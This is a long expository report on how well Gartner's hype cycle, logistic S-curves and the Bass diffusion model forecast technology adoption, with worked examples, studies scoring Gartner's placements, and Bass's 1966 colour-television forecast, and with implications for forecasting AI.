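# How well hype-cycle and diffusion models forecast technology, and what that means for AI

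## What the models claim and how a forecast is scored

Technology forecasting estimates what a new technology will be able to do, when people will adopt it and how much they will use it. Firms use forecasts to time their investments, and governments use them to plan for future needs. For artificial intelligence (AI), forecasts also help estimate how soon its risks will arrive. Forecasters commonly use two kinds of curve. The hype cycle, which the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995, tracks expectations of a technology as they rise, collapse and partly recover. Diffusion models track the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology, which typically grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. Forecasters can instead collect similar past cases, known together as a reference class, and look at how those cases turned out.

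### The three approaches

Gartner divides the hype cycle into five phases, which run from an "innovation trigger" through a peak and a trough to a "plateau of productivity". Its analysts place individual technologies on the curve and forecast how many years each will take to reach the plateau. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, place most of the curve before adoption begins in earnest. If they are right, the hype cycle mostly covers a period when diffusion models are of little use because there are few if any adopters to count.

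They also criticize the vertical axis, which stands for expectation in some versions and visibility in others. Researchers looking for the pattern have counted patents, news coverage and web searches, which may not peak at the same time. Gartner adds to the confusion by describing hype cycles as a picture of "maturity and adoption". Evidence on whether technologies generally follow the curve "remains mixed", according to *Modeling Hype*, a simulation study of how such cycles might arise.

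Diffusion models have a firmer empirical basis because adopters can be counted. In the simplest version, people adopt a product through the influence of those who already have it, much as an infection spreads, and growth slows when few people remain to persuade. The Bass model, the best known of the family, adds people who adopt independently. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) describes a rival explanation that does not involve imitation. Buyers differ in how good or cheap a product must be before they want it, so more of them adopt it as it improves. Both mechanisms produce an S-curve, so the shape alone does not show which is at work.

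The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the reference class as a remedy for over-optimistic plans. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains that the forecaster places a project in the distribution of outcomes of similar past projects, without trying to foresee the particular events that will help or hinder it. If, for example, 12 of 40 comparable household technologies reached half of all homes within twenty years, the base rate is 30%, and a forecast for the forty-first starts there. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, acknowledges that the method may miss an extreme outcome that has no precedent in the class.

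### Attention, capability, adoption and intensity of use

People often misjudge how far a technology has progressed because they confuse four quantities. Attention is how much people talk about a technology and expect of it. Capability is what it can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use it at all, and intensity of use is how often they use it and for how much of their work.

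The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical measure of adoption, the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who report using a technology. This measure counts a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses one all day, so it can miss large differences in how much people use the technology. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, examined OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to organisations. The volume of text and code that the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, the volume grew roughly fourfold. A forecaster who tracked only the number of customers would have missed the growth within this group, because every firm in it was already a customer.

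Capability and adoption also follow separate curves, although writers call both S-curves. Performance can level off. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of the airspeed record, which has stood near 3,500 km/h since the last of several generations of engine reached its limit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to what AI models can do, not to how many people use them.

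Woo and Magee compared how fast 18 products spread in the United States with how fast their core technologies improved. The products included the car, the washing machine, the DVD player and the MRI scanner, and yearly improvement ranged from under 3% for tractor engines to nearly 48% for MRI. Products with faster-improving technology spread faster, most clearly between market entry and adoption by 10% of potential buyers. The link weakened after that. Woo and Magee found that performance kept improving without a slowdown to match the one in adoption, and they concluded that adoption slows because the market fills rather than because the technology stops improving.

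That conclusion is plausible, but their test of it is rather weak. The "later" period for each product begins in the same year as the early one and stops when half the market has bought, so the two periods overlap and the test can't detect a slowdown after that point. Even so, a flattening count of users is poor evidence that a technology has stopped improving, and rapid improvement doesn't guarantee that the count will keep rising.

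### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = L/(1 + A·exp(−rt))

Here y is the level of adoption at time t, and L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs, and exp is the exponential function. The constant A sets the starting point. At t = 0, y equals L/(1 + A), so a curve that starts at 1% and has a ceiling of 100% has A = 99. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where adoption is half the ceiling.

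Two hypothetical technologies each start in 1% of households and have r = 0.8 a year, but the first will end up in every household and the second in one out of five.

| Years from start | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| 6 | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 19.4% |

After two years the gap is well under one percentage point, which is within the error of many surveys. After six years one technology is in more than three times as many homes as the other. The gap is small at first because each technology grows at a rate of r·y·(1 − y/L). The ceiling, L, affects only the factor in brackets, which is close to 1 while y is small, whatever the value of L. At the start that factor is 0.99 for the first technology and 0.95 for the second.

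A real forecaster has a harder task because r is also unknown. Growth at 0.89 a year towards a ceiling of 20% also gives 4.8% after two years, and after one year it is less than a tenth of a percentage point from the 100% curve. Early readings therefore fit fast growth towards a low ceiling about as well as slightly slower growth towards a high one.

A simulation in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a post on John D. Cook's mathematics blog, shows how hard it is to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling from early data. The simulation generated points from a known logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added noise and used a standard program to estimate the ceiling. The program failed to find an answer from points in the lower tail only, and from points up to the midpoint. When the data extended well past the midpoint, to 88% of the ceiling, the program returned estimates, but they ranged from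 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated trials. Generating more points did not fix the fits that had failed. The noise was large compared with the lowest readings, so cleaner data would give somewhat better results, but this was also an easy case because the curve was known to be logistic.

*A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (2014) proposes estimating the ceiling earlier, from the point where the curve's third derivative (the rate at which the acceleration changes) falls to zero. This happens at 21% of the ceiling, so a forecaster who finds the point can multiply the level there by a little under five to get the ceiling. The mathematics is correct, but the point is hard to locate because estimating a third derivative from yearly readings means taking differences three times, and each step magnifies the error. For the two technologies above, the first four yearly readings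 give third differences of about 1.3 and 0.2 percentage points. If each reading carries an independent survey error of half a point, the typical error in each third difference is more than two points, which is larger than the gap between them.

Forecasts also tend to show trends levelling off too soon. Theodore Modis, who wrote the passage on logistic forecasts in the multi-author review *Forecasting* (2020), warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make the bias worse. He advises trying several fits and, where there is good justification, favouring the one with the highest ceiling. People who draw curves by judgement can make the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten cites United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline levelling off even though it continued.

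### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored only if it names a quantity, a threshold and a date. "AI will be mainstream in business by 2025" names only a date. Even if "mainstream" is defined as half of all firms, the result depends on how AI use is measured. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites official statistics showing that 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, and a survey in which 88% of organisations used it in at least one business function. The forecast is wrong by the first measure and right by the second, so a forecaster who had not chosen a measure beforehand could pick the one that made it right.

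According to *Operational Research* (2023), the main rule of evaluation is to measure a model's performance on data that was not used to fit it, which is called a holdout test. The forecaster fits the model to the early part of a series, projects it forward and compares the projection with what followed. A stricter version repeats the test with successively later cut-offs, so that the result does not depend on one lucky starting year.

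Analysts often score forecasts by percentage error, the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome, and average it over many forecasts. This score can penalize forecasts that are too high more heavily, because when a quantity cannot fall below zero, a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. For example, a forecast of 55% adoption is off by more than 200% if the outcome is 17%, but if the two numbers are swapped, the error is only 69%.

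Whether a 30% error is good depends on how hard the series is to predict, so forecasters usually compare a model's error with that of a naive forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the simplest version, which repeats the last known value. If the series is a random walk, no method can do better on average. For a technology that is spreading, a fairer comparison is a forecast that continues the trend, which can be more accurate than a more elaborate model. In the example above, a straight line through the first two years of readings for the technology with the 20% ceiling gives 12% for year six. The true figure is 17%, and an S-curve with the ceiling wrongly set at 100% gives 55%.

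*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) ran a holdout test of this kind on 148 series, each a monthly count of research papers posted in one field. It fitted S-curves to the first third of each series, and separately to the first two-thirds, and forecast the next three years. It compared these forecasts with those from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent values and errors. The median percentage error was 36% for the S-curves and 38% for ARIMA, but the mean was 985% for the S-curves and 50% for ARIMA, because a minority of the S-curve forecasts were wildly wrong. The paper attributes these failures to quiet series in which no growth spurt had yet occurred. An S-curve has to contain a spurt somewhere, and the fitting procedure put it just after the last observation, where there were no data to rule it out.

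The study concludes that practitioners should prefer the simple benchmark, but its figures support this more for young fields than for mature ones. In the subset of fields for which it reports the two stages separately, S-curves fitted to the first two-thirds of the series had a lower mean error than the benchmark, 35% against 50%. When the S-curves were fitted to only the first third, their mean error was nearly 5,900%. Counts of papers also differ from counts of adopters, and a monthly count may not follow an S-curve even where the running total does.

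Probabilistic forecasts should also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should occur, and her 90% ranges should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Judging this takes a long record of forecasts. Good calibration is not enough by itself, since a forecaster who always quotes the correct base rate will be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. Spyros Makridakis reports in the closing part of *Forecasting* that ranges are usually too narrow, often considerably so. S-curve forecasts often can't be checked for calibration because, as Modis notes in the same review, forecasters seldom attach any uncertainty to the ceiling or the growth rate.

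### Survivorship and hindsight

Published S-curves often fit their data closely, but this doesn't prove that the model forecasts well. The analyst fits a finished curve to data that already show the ceiling, which a forecaster at 4% adoption would have needed to know in advance. With L, A and r all free to vary, the logistic formula can fit almost any series that rises smoothly and then stops. Hindsight also helps in less visible ways, because the analyst knows which product to count, what start date to use and who turned out to be a potential buyer.

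Survivorship bias also makes the models look more accurate than they are. Researchers can draw a full adoption curve only for a technology that was widely adopted, and all 18 products in Woo and Magee's sample reached more than half of their market. Such a sample is reasonable for studying how fast successful products spread, but it can't show how likely a product now at 2% is to succeed. If twenty of a hundred products at 2% go on to pass 50%, a model built on those twenty would forecast success for all hundred and be wrong about eighty, yet a test on the twenty alone would show a perfect record. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors therefore require a reference class to include both successful and unsuccessful projects, and they admit that finding good data on past projects is the hardest part of the work.

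The hype cycle is more exposed to both problems. An observer can identify a trough only after the technology recovers. Until then, a technology that will recover looks the same as one that will disappear, and supporters can call any collapse the trough before the plateau. Unless they give a date for the recovery, no outcome can count against them. The vertical axis is also loosely defined, so a historian who can choose among news stories, patents and web searches will probably find a series that rose and fell at about the right time. A fair test has to start with what Gartner published in a given year about every technology on its curve, including those that later disappeared.

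## Gartner's hype-cycle placements since 1995

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew the first hype cycle in 1995 for a one-off research note. Clients asked for updates, and other analysts began to draw the curve for their own fields. By 2021 Gartner had more than a hundred different charts covering nearly 2,000 technologies. The best known is the yearly chart of emerging technologies. For the 2016 edition, Gartner started from more than 2,000 technologies and kept the few it expected to matter most to its clients' planning (Gartner, 2016). The chart's record therefore shows how well Gartner judged technologies it already thought promising, and the average new technology may well do worse.

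### Phases, thresholds and speeds

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) sets out the model in enough detail to test. It describes what happens in each phase and roughly how much of the "target audience" (the people or firms the technology is for) has adopted the technology by then.

| Phase | What happens | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, but only prototypes exist | None |
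| Peak | Vendors multiply, and a few bold firms try expensive early products | Almost none |
| Trough | Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and vendors merge or close | Under 5% |
| Slope | Better products appear, and more cautious firms begin to try them | From under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau | Mainstream adoption begins | About 30% and rising |

The word "plateau" is misleading, because Linden and Fenn put the plateau where the adoption curve starts to climb most steeply. A technology that reaches it may have most of its growth ahead. The last phases can also pass quickly. If adoption follows a logistic curve that eventually reaches every household, with a growth rate of 0.8 a year as in the earlier example, it goes from 5% to 30% of households in about 2.6 years.

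According to Linden and Fenn, media speculation drives the first rise in the curve, and better products and growing adoption drive the second. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) says the hype cycle combines two curves, one for hype and one for the technology's maturity, and notes that researchers have only sketchily worked out how the two interact.

Suppose hype peaks at 100 in year two and then fades, following 100·exp(−(t − 2)²/2), while maturity rises towards 60 along the logistic curve 60/(1 + exp(−(t − 7))).

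| Year | Hype | Maturity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 100.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 |

The sum of hype and maturity has a peak, a trough and a plateau, even though hype doesn't rise again after it fades and maturity never falls. A curve of this shape is therefore not evidence that people lost faith in a technology and then regained it.

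Linden and Fenn distinguish three speeds. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, pass through the cycle in two to four years, "normal" ones in five to eight, and "long-fuse" ones, such as email and the internet, in one or two decades. According to the report, a technology will probably move fast if it is simple, valuable and able to run on existing infrastructure, and slowly if it needs new infrastructure, scarce skills, regulation or major changes in how firms work. These signs may be more useful to a forecaster than the curve, because she can check them before adoption begins. Without them, a forecast from the model could be anything from two years to twenty, and Linden and Fenn concede that the fastest technologies are hard to spot in advance.

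### Do the exceptions leave anything to test?

Linden and Fenn also list technologies that depart from the usual path. "Phoenix" technologies, which they say include AI, intelligent agents and biometrics, repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few buyers. They usually stay in the trough for a long time before becoming obsolete or reappearing inside other products. Fast-track technologies can skip the peak and the trough. Others merge with a neighbouring field, shrink to a niche or disappear when a competitor overtakes them.

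Together, these exceptions cover almost everything that could happen to a technology. If an analyst can choose the category afterwards, no outcome can count against the model. Linden and Fenn, for example, list video on demand as a ghost, held back by weak demand, and elsewhere in the same report as a long-fuse technology that keeps "emerging". It has since become a mass market as streaming. That fits the long-fuse label and doesn't quite contradict the ghost label, because ghosts can return.

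A strict researcher can still test the model. Linden and Fenn write that "most technologies conform to the Hype Cycle", a claim she can check by counting every exception as a miss. She can also use the 5% and 30% thresholds if she fixes the target audience at the start. Linden and Fenn allow the audience to change as a technology develops, so a product meant for every office could end up in a few hundred laboratories and still reach 30% of its new, smaller market.

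### How analysts place a technology

Gartner's analysts decide placements by consensus. Linden and Fenn explain that early positions depend mostly on hype, while later ones depend more on performance and adoption. A technology can also have several positions at once for different uses. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

Gartner analysts have described in interviews how they place technologies on the chart. Each technology may have its own "owner", who draws on market forecasts, vendor briefings, conversations with clients, press coverage and Google search trends. The owner chooses a position, which one analyst called a "judgment call", and then has to defend it to colleagues. Another analyst said that 50 or 60 people might argue over a single chart and that as many as 400 had contributed to some charts.

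Debate among analysts probably removes some bad placements. Experienced analysts said that newer colleagues tend to move their technologies forward on the curve every year, with or without evidence, and that peers demand reasons for the moves. But outsiders can't repeat the negotiation to see whether it produces the same placement, as they could with a formula and published data.

Some of the analysts' working rules also distort the record. One analyst said that Gartner never moves a dot backwards, because that would mean "admitting you're wrong". If a technology has been moved along the curve too soon, the analyst responsible for it leaves it in place and waits for the market to catch up. Charts made under this rule will show technologies advancing along the curve even when they have stalled. Gartner sometimes breaks the rule, as in 2024, when it moved edge AI (which runs on local devices)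 and cloud AI services back from their 2023 positions.

Another analyst described a three-year limit on how long a technology may stay on the chart. Gartner introduced it because "perennial favourites" were taking up space that clients might have wanted for newer ideas. The limit is reasonable for a publication, but it makes the chart a poor long-term record, because a normal technology needs five to eight years to complete the cycle and would have to leave the chart partway through.

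The smartphone is the analysts' own favourite example of a miss. One of them tells new colleagues to "remember the smartphone", which he recalls Gartner overlooking. But David Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, points out that "Smartphone" did appear on the 2006 chart, a year before the first iPhone went on sale. It was already on the slope, apparently without having passed through the earlier phases, so the chart had given clients no early warning.

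Placements can also affect what happens next. Analysts said that vendors sometimes change their plans to suit the chart, and that some large American banks used it to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. One client complained of buying a technology early because Gartner had expected it to move at a certain speed, but it languished. A poor placement that frightens off investors may help cause the failure it seems to predict. So even an accurate placement is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks.

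### Tests against what happened

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) tested the hype cycle by following technologies from one Gartner chart to the next. They used the energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which contained 46 technologies. They also measured public attention independently of Gartner, by counting news articles and web searches about tidal power, solar panels and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base its placements on an explicit mathematical model.

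The study is more convincing as a criticism of Gartner's method than as evidence that hype cycles are rare. Three technologies are too few to show how often placements match public attention. Seven yearly charts barely cover the time a normal technology takes to complete the curve, and energy technologies often take longer.

*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) reports a search for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases, which found "incongruences" in Gartner's reports. It suggests that researchers instead look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within other models of the technology life cycle. The problems appear even in Gartner's own data, where the pattern should be easiest to find because analysts place every technology on a curve that already has the expected shape. The chart has no position for a technology that rises without a later fall.

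The broadest review of Gartner's emerging-technologies chart is *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures. The firm says the chart's predictions held up "Not that well". Mullany found that more than 200 technologies had appeared on the chart, over 50 of them for only one year. Few went through an identifiable hype cycle, and Gartner failed to identify most of the period's important technologies early in their adoption.

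The 50 or so technologies that appeared only once are hard to interpret. As CMSWire's *Gartner Names 7 Hype Cycle Technologies* explains, a technology can leave the chart because it has reached the mass market. Gartner may also have renamed it, merged it with another entry or needed the space. When Gartner abruptly dropped "big data", some commentators inferred that it had progressed more slowly than expected, but the chart didn't show whether they were right. Mullany's finding about missed technologies avoids this problem because it is based on when Gartner noticed technologies that are known to have succeeded.

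In *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies*, Rantanen (2016) counted news articles instead of using Gartner's placements. He covered 16 technologies and related concepts, such as landfill gas and waste incineration, in the United States, Germany and Brazil, from the first article he could find to March 2015. News coverage strongly resembled the hype cycle for two of them in the United States and two others in Germany. Coverage of three more might have been approaching a peak. Brazil had too few articles to show any trend.

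No technology showed a strong resemblance in both countries. This is evidence against treating the hype cycle as a path that a technology follows, since the same technology followed it in one country and not in the other. But waste management is a narrow field whose technologies rarely excite the public. News counts also measure only attention, so they can't show whether sales recovered when coverage did.

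In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist (2024) traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement to disappointment to widespread adoption. Many others spread without any collapse. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, it estimated six in ten do not recover.

If these estimates are right, 20 of every 100 technologies complete the cycle, and those 20 are the four in ten that recover from the trough. That means about 50 enter the trough, about 30 of those never recover, and the other 50 never have a trough at all. This assumes that The Economist treated recovery and widespread adoption as the same outcome. On these numbers, a forecaster who expected every technology in the trough to recover would be wrong about 60% of the time.

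All of these tests depend on how the researcher handles renamed technologies. Linden and Fenn note that in the 1990s machine learning merged with statistical methods to become "data mining". A researcher who tracked the name "machine learning" would have recorded that the technology vanished, and might have counted its later return as a new technology.

Coding the outcomes is just as uncertain. In 2009 Gartner put cloud computing, e-books and internet television at the peak, according to IndustryWeek's *Cloud Computing at Peak of its 'Hype Cycle'*. All three are now in wide use, so a researcher who looked only at the outcome would count three successes. If she also required a trough, she would have to define it as fewer news stories, lower sales or cancelled projects, and each definition could give a different answer. Some failures may also be temporary. A count made in 2003 would probably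 have treated video on demand as a technology that did not recover. Different rules could therefore change The Economist's "perhaps a fifth" a good deal, but it would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for Linden and Fenn's "most" to be right.

### Estimates of years to the plateau

Gartner usually gives the time to the plateau as a range, such as five to ten years. These estimates are the most testable part of the chart, because they set a deadline and Linden and Fenn's 30% threshold defines what should happen by then. But no published study appears to have systematically scored the estimates.

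The evidence is scattered. Mullany notes that the first chart, in 1995, showed speech recognition as almost mature, but it took decades more to mature. In 2016 Gartner estimated that autonomous vehicles were more than ten years away, after estimating five to ten years a year earlier. A few cases like these can't show how often the estimates fail, since critics tend to remember the worst ones.

Gartner now says innovations commonly take three to five years to pass through the whole cycle, which is shorter than the five to eight years Linden and Fenn gave for normal technologies. The newer figure is also hard to reconcile with Mullany's review. If three to five years were typical, two decades of charts should show many innovations completing the cycle, but he found few.

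A proper test would need adoption data for each technology, a fixed target audience, and a naive forecast for comparison, such as five to ten years for every technology. If most successful technologies take that long, Gartner could score well without being able to tell fast ones from slow ones.

Some of Gartner's errors can be found without adoption data by comparing its forecasts for the same technology. If Gartner said in 2005 that a technology was five to ten years from the plateau, it would have expected the plateau between 2010 and 2015. If it gave the same range in 2016, the new window would be 2021 to 2026. The windows don't overlap, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Counting how often this happens across a full set of charts would put a lower limit on Gartner's error rate.

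### AI on the charts before 2022

AI fits the standard curve poorly, as Gartner's analysts recognised early on. In 2003 Linden and Fenn called it "perpetually emerging" and said that fascination with it far exceeded its real capabilities. They observed that several AI technologies of the 1980s, including expert systems (which apply rules taken from human specialists), had ended up in niches but might re-emerge. This was a fair description of AI's history, but it was of little use as a forecast because it gave no date or probability for the next revival.

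*Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reports that Gartner's 2016 chart put machine learning at the peak, with smart robots close behind. Taken literally, that placement meant a slump was coming. Some firms were no doubt disappointed with their projects, but interest in machine learning did not generally collapse, and the field went on to produce today's language models.

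The same chart left out deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers and that produced those models. Analytics India Magazine (2016) called the omission surprising and noted that "general-purpose machine intelligence" had just appeared at the start of the curve. A reader could therefore have concluded that AI in 2016 was at the peak or that it had barely begun, depending on which label she looked up.

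A year later Gartner named "AI everywhere" as one of three "megatrends" for the next five to ten years. That was a good call, though too vague to score. Gartner also noticed generative AI early. *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the term appeared in a Gartner hype-cycle report in 2020, while Goldman began seeing it often in her email only in the summer of 2022. Gartner deserves some credit, but a company that tracks nearly 2,000 technologies will mention many successful ones early. To judge its skill, one would also have to know how many of the other technologies it added in 2020 failed.

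### Models that generate the curve

When public enthusiasm does rise, fall and recover, the pattern doesn't reveal its cause, because several simulations produce similar curves in different ways. In the model in *Modeling Hype*, people base their expectations on how well a technology performs, but media attention inflates those expectations. Expectations overshoot, disappointment slows adoption, and adoption recovers as the technology improves. The depth and timing of the slump depend on how strongly the media react, how slowly people revise their expectations and how fast developers learn. These results are preliminary, and the model hasn't yet been calibrated on industry data.

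*Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) shows that social dynamics alone can generate the whole curve, including the recovery, even if the technology never improves. This undermines the common view that returning enthusiasm on the slope is a sign that a technology has matured. The paper doesn't show that such recoveries are common, but an analyst who sees interest return must still check performance and adoption separately.

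Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, trace booms and busts to investment. They build two models and then combine them. The one that produces business cycles has three equations, for the supply of a product (x), the demand for it (y) and the investment in it (z):

dx/dt = b·z − d·x

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u) − α·x·y

dz/dt = α·x·y − c·z

Investment adds to supply at rate b, and supply declines at rate d. Demand grows along a logistic curve towards a ceiling, u, but falls as buyers get what they want (the term α·x·y). Their purchases attract new investment, which would otherwise decline at rate c. Supply reflects past investment, so it can keep growing after demand has started to fall. If investment is too strong, the market swings between glut and shortage.

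The other model connects many technologies in a network, so that progress in one raises the limit for its neighbours. When Roman and Bertolotti combine the two models, booms and busts can become chaotic if investment is too high or progress spreads too readily between technologies. The combined model reproduces the trading pattern of non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible. They argue that the same forces could bring another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up.

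The number of peaks in this model isn't fixed and a plateau may never come, so it resembles Linden and Fenn's phoenix technologies more than their standard curve. The model is also chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start grow into large ones, so even a forecaster who knew the right equations could not predict when a distant slump would come. But the model's match to one speculative market is weak evidence that AI behaves the same way, because many models can produce irregular booms.

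### Fenn's defence

Fenn calls the hype cycle "a mirror held up to reality", not a prophecy, and says it began as an "adopter beware" message for companies tempted to buy too soon. In The Register (2006), she advised readers to be "selectively aggressive" by looking early at technologies that could really help their business and letting other firms learn the hard lessons about the rest. The 2003 report partly supports her, since it calls the hype cycle an educational tool and recommends other methods for choosing between technologies.

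But Gartner has also sold the curve as a guide to the future. The 2003 report states that the curve "establishes the expectation" that most technologies will "inevitably" go through enthusiasm and disillusionment. The review *A model for picking technology winners?* describes *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, Fenn's book with her colleague Mark Raskino, as offering managers a "proven way to anticipate the future of innovation". Gartner's estimates of the years to the plateau are also forecasts. Fenn herself calls a colleague's use of the curve in 1999 to predict the dot-com crash "a really nice validation", so failed predictions must count against the curve.

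Her practical advice holds up better than the model, mainly because it doesn't depend on the curve. A firm can avoid buying a technology just for its popularity without knowing whether a trough will follow. The advice not to reject a technology merely because it has gone out of fashion is also reasonable if four in ten recover. But that recovery rate would not justify treating the trough as a stage on the way to success. Gartner now concedes that "some fall off along the way", though if The Economist is right, most technologies that reach the trough do not recover.

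## Bass-model forecasts of televisions, appliances and mobile phones

Diffusion forecasts are easier to check than hype-cycle placements because firms and governments keep records of sales. The Bass model is named after the marketing professor Frank Bass, who tested it on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and made a long-range forecast for colour television. On the historical data, the model predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. *Diffusion of New Products* later called its sales pattern an "empirical generalization" that had recurred across many products and countries, though a recurring pattern can still be hard to forecast.

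### How the model works

Let F(t) be the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product by time t. The rate at which the remaining people buy is (dF/dt)/(1 − F). Bass assumed that this rate has a constant part, p, and a part that grows with the number of earlier buyers, qF:

(dF/dt)/(1 − F) = p + qF

The constant p stands for people who adopt independently, for instance because of advertising, and q measures the strength of imitation. Multiplying both sides by 1 − F gives the model's usual form:

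dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Sales are m·dF/dt, where m is the number of people who will ever buy. As the product spreads, sales are pushed up because there are more buyers to imitate, and pushed down because fewer people are left to buy. If q is larger than p, sales rise to a peak and then fall. If q is smaller, sales are highest at launch. DecisionPro's *The Bass Model*, a technical note on marketing, gives blockbuster films as an example of this second pattern.

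To solve the equation, put everything containing F on one side and integrate. Nobody has bought at launch, so F(0) = 0, and the result is:

ln[(p + qF)/(1 − F)] = (p + q)t + ln p

Rearranging gives the share who have bought at any time:

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·exp(−(p + q)t))

The peak follows from the original equation. Multiplied out, its right-hand side is p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola whose highest point is at F = (q − p)/(2q). Putting that value into the logarithmic equation gives the time of the peak:

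t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

If p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, sales peak after about 6.2 years. By then, 46% of the m eventual buyers have bought, and sales are running at about 11% of m a year.

| Years from launch | Share of eventual buyers who have bought | Annual rate of sales, as a share of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 43.9% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 65.2% | 9.7% |
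| 10 | 81.3% | 6.3% |

The size of the market, m, doesn't appear in the formula for t*. A forecaster who knew p and q could therefore predict the peak year correctly even if her estimate of m were ten times too high. In practice she usually has to estimate all three from the same few sales figures, so a mistake in one affects the others.

The basic model also covers only first purchases, whereas the industry's sales figures include second sets and replacements for worn-out ones. The model's most famous forecast is therefore harder to score than it first appears.

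### Colour television

Bass made his colour television forecast in 1966, when sales were booming. INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile first published by his university, reports that companies had built capacity for 14 million sets. Bass predicted that sales would peak in 1968 at around 7 million or a little less. He recalled getting angry letters and phone calls, and said some people on Wall Street were "especially nasty".

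Other forecasters expected rapid growth to continue. Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million sets in 1967 and thought smaller, cheaper models could push sales higher. TIME reported that the broadcaster NBC estimated another 6.5 million homes would get colour that year, which would raise the share of television homes with colour from 16% to 28%. Manufacturers were counting on sales of more than 7 million. By the summer of 1967 they had cut their estimate by a million, and TIME found that about 1.3 million sets the industry had expected to sell by then were still in warehouses and stockrooms.

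USITC, the federal commission that investigates the effects of imports, later collected figures from the manufacturers.

| Year | Shipments of US-made colour sets (millions) | US production plus imports (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 1967 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 1968 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 1969 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 1970 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Shipments of American-made sets peaked in 1968, as Bass had forecast, and total supply peaked a year later. His figure of about 7 million was roughly 15% too high. Ward's range for 1967 was 16% to 25% too high, so Bass was only a little more accurate about the size of the market. His main achievement was predicting that growth was about to stop.

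Bass's forecast was also more accurate than simple benchmarks. According to TIME, sales rose from 2.7 million sets in 1965 to 4.7 million in 1966. A forecast of no further change would have been about 20% too low for 1968, and a forecast that sales would keep rising by 2 million a year would have been more than 45% too high. These comparisons are rough because they set sales against supply, but Bass's forecast was so much closer than the trend that this doesn't matter much.

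The story about excess capacity is plausible, but the figure of 14 million is hard to confirm because the USITC had no data on industry-wide capacity in those years. Several producers told it that their American factories had run at about half of capacity in 1970.

Sales later exceeded the 1968 peak. A later USITC investigation found that shipments of American-made sets reached 7.4 million in 1973. Imports brought the total market to around 9 million. A manufacturer that had assumed the market would never exceed Bass's peak might have closed factories it needed five years later.

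This doesn't refute Bass, because many of the later buyers already owned a colour set. By 1976 about 40% of sales were replacements and another 25% went to homes adding a set. The remaining 35%, about 3 million of the 9 million sets sold that year, went to first-time buyers. First purchases may well have peaked around 1968 even though total sales did not.

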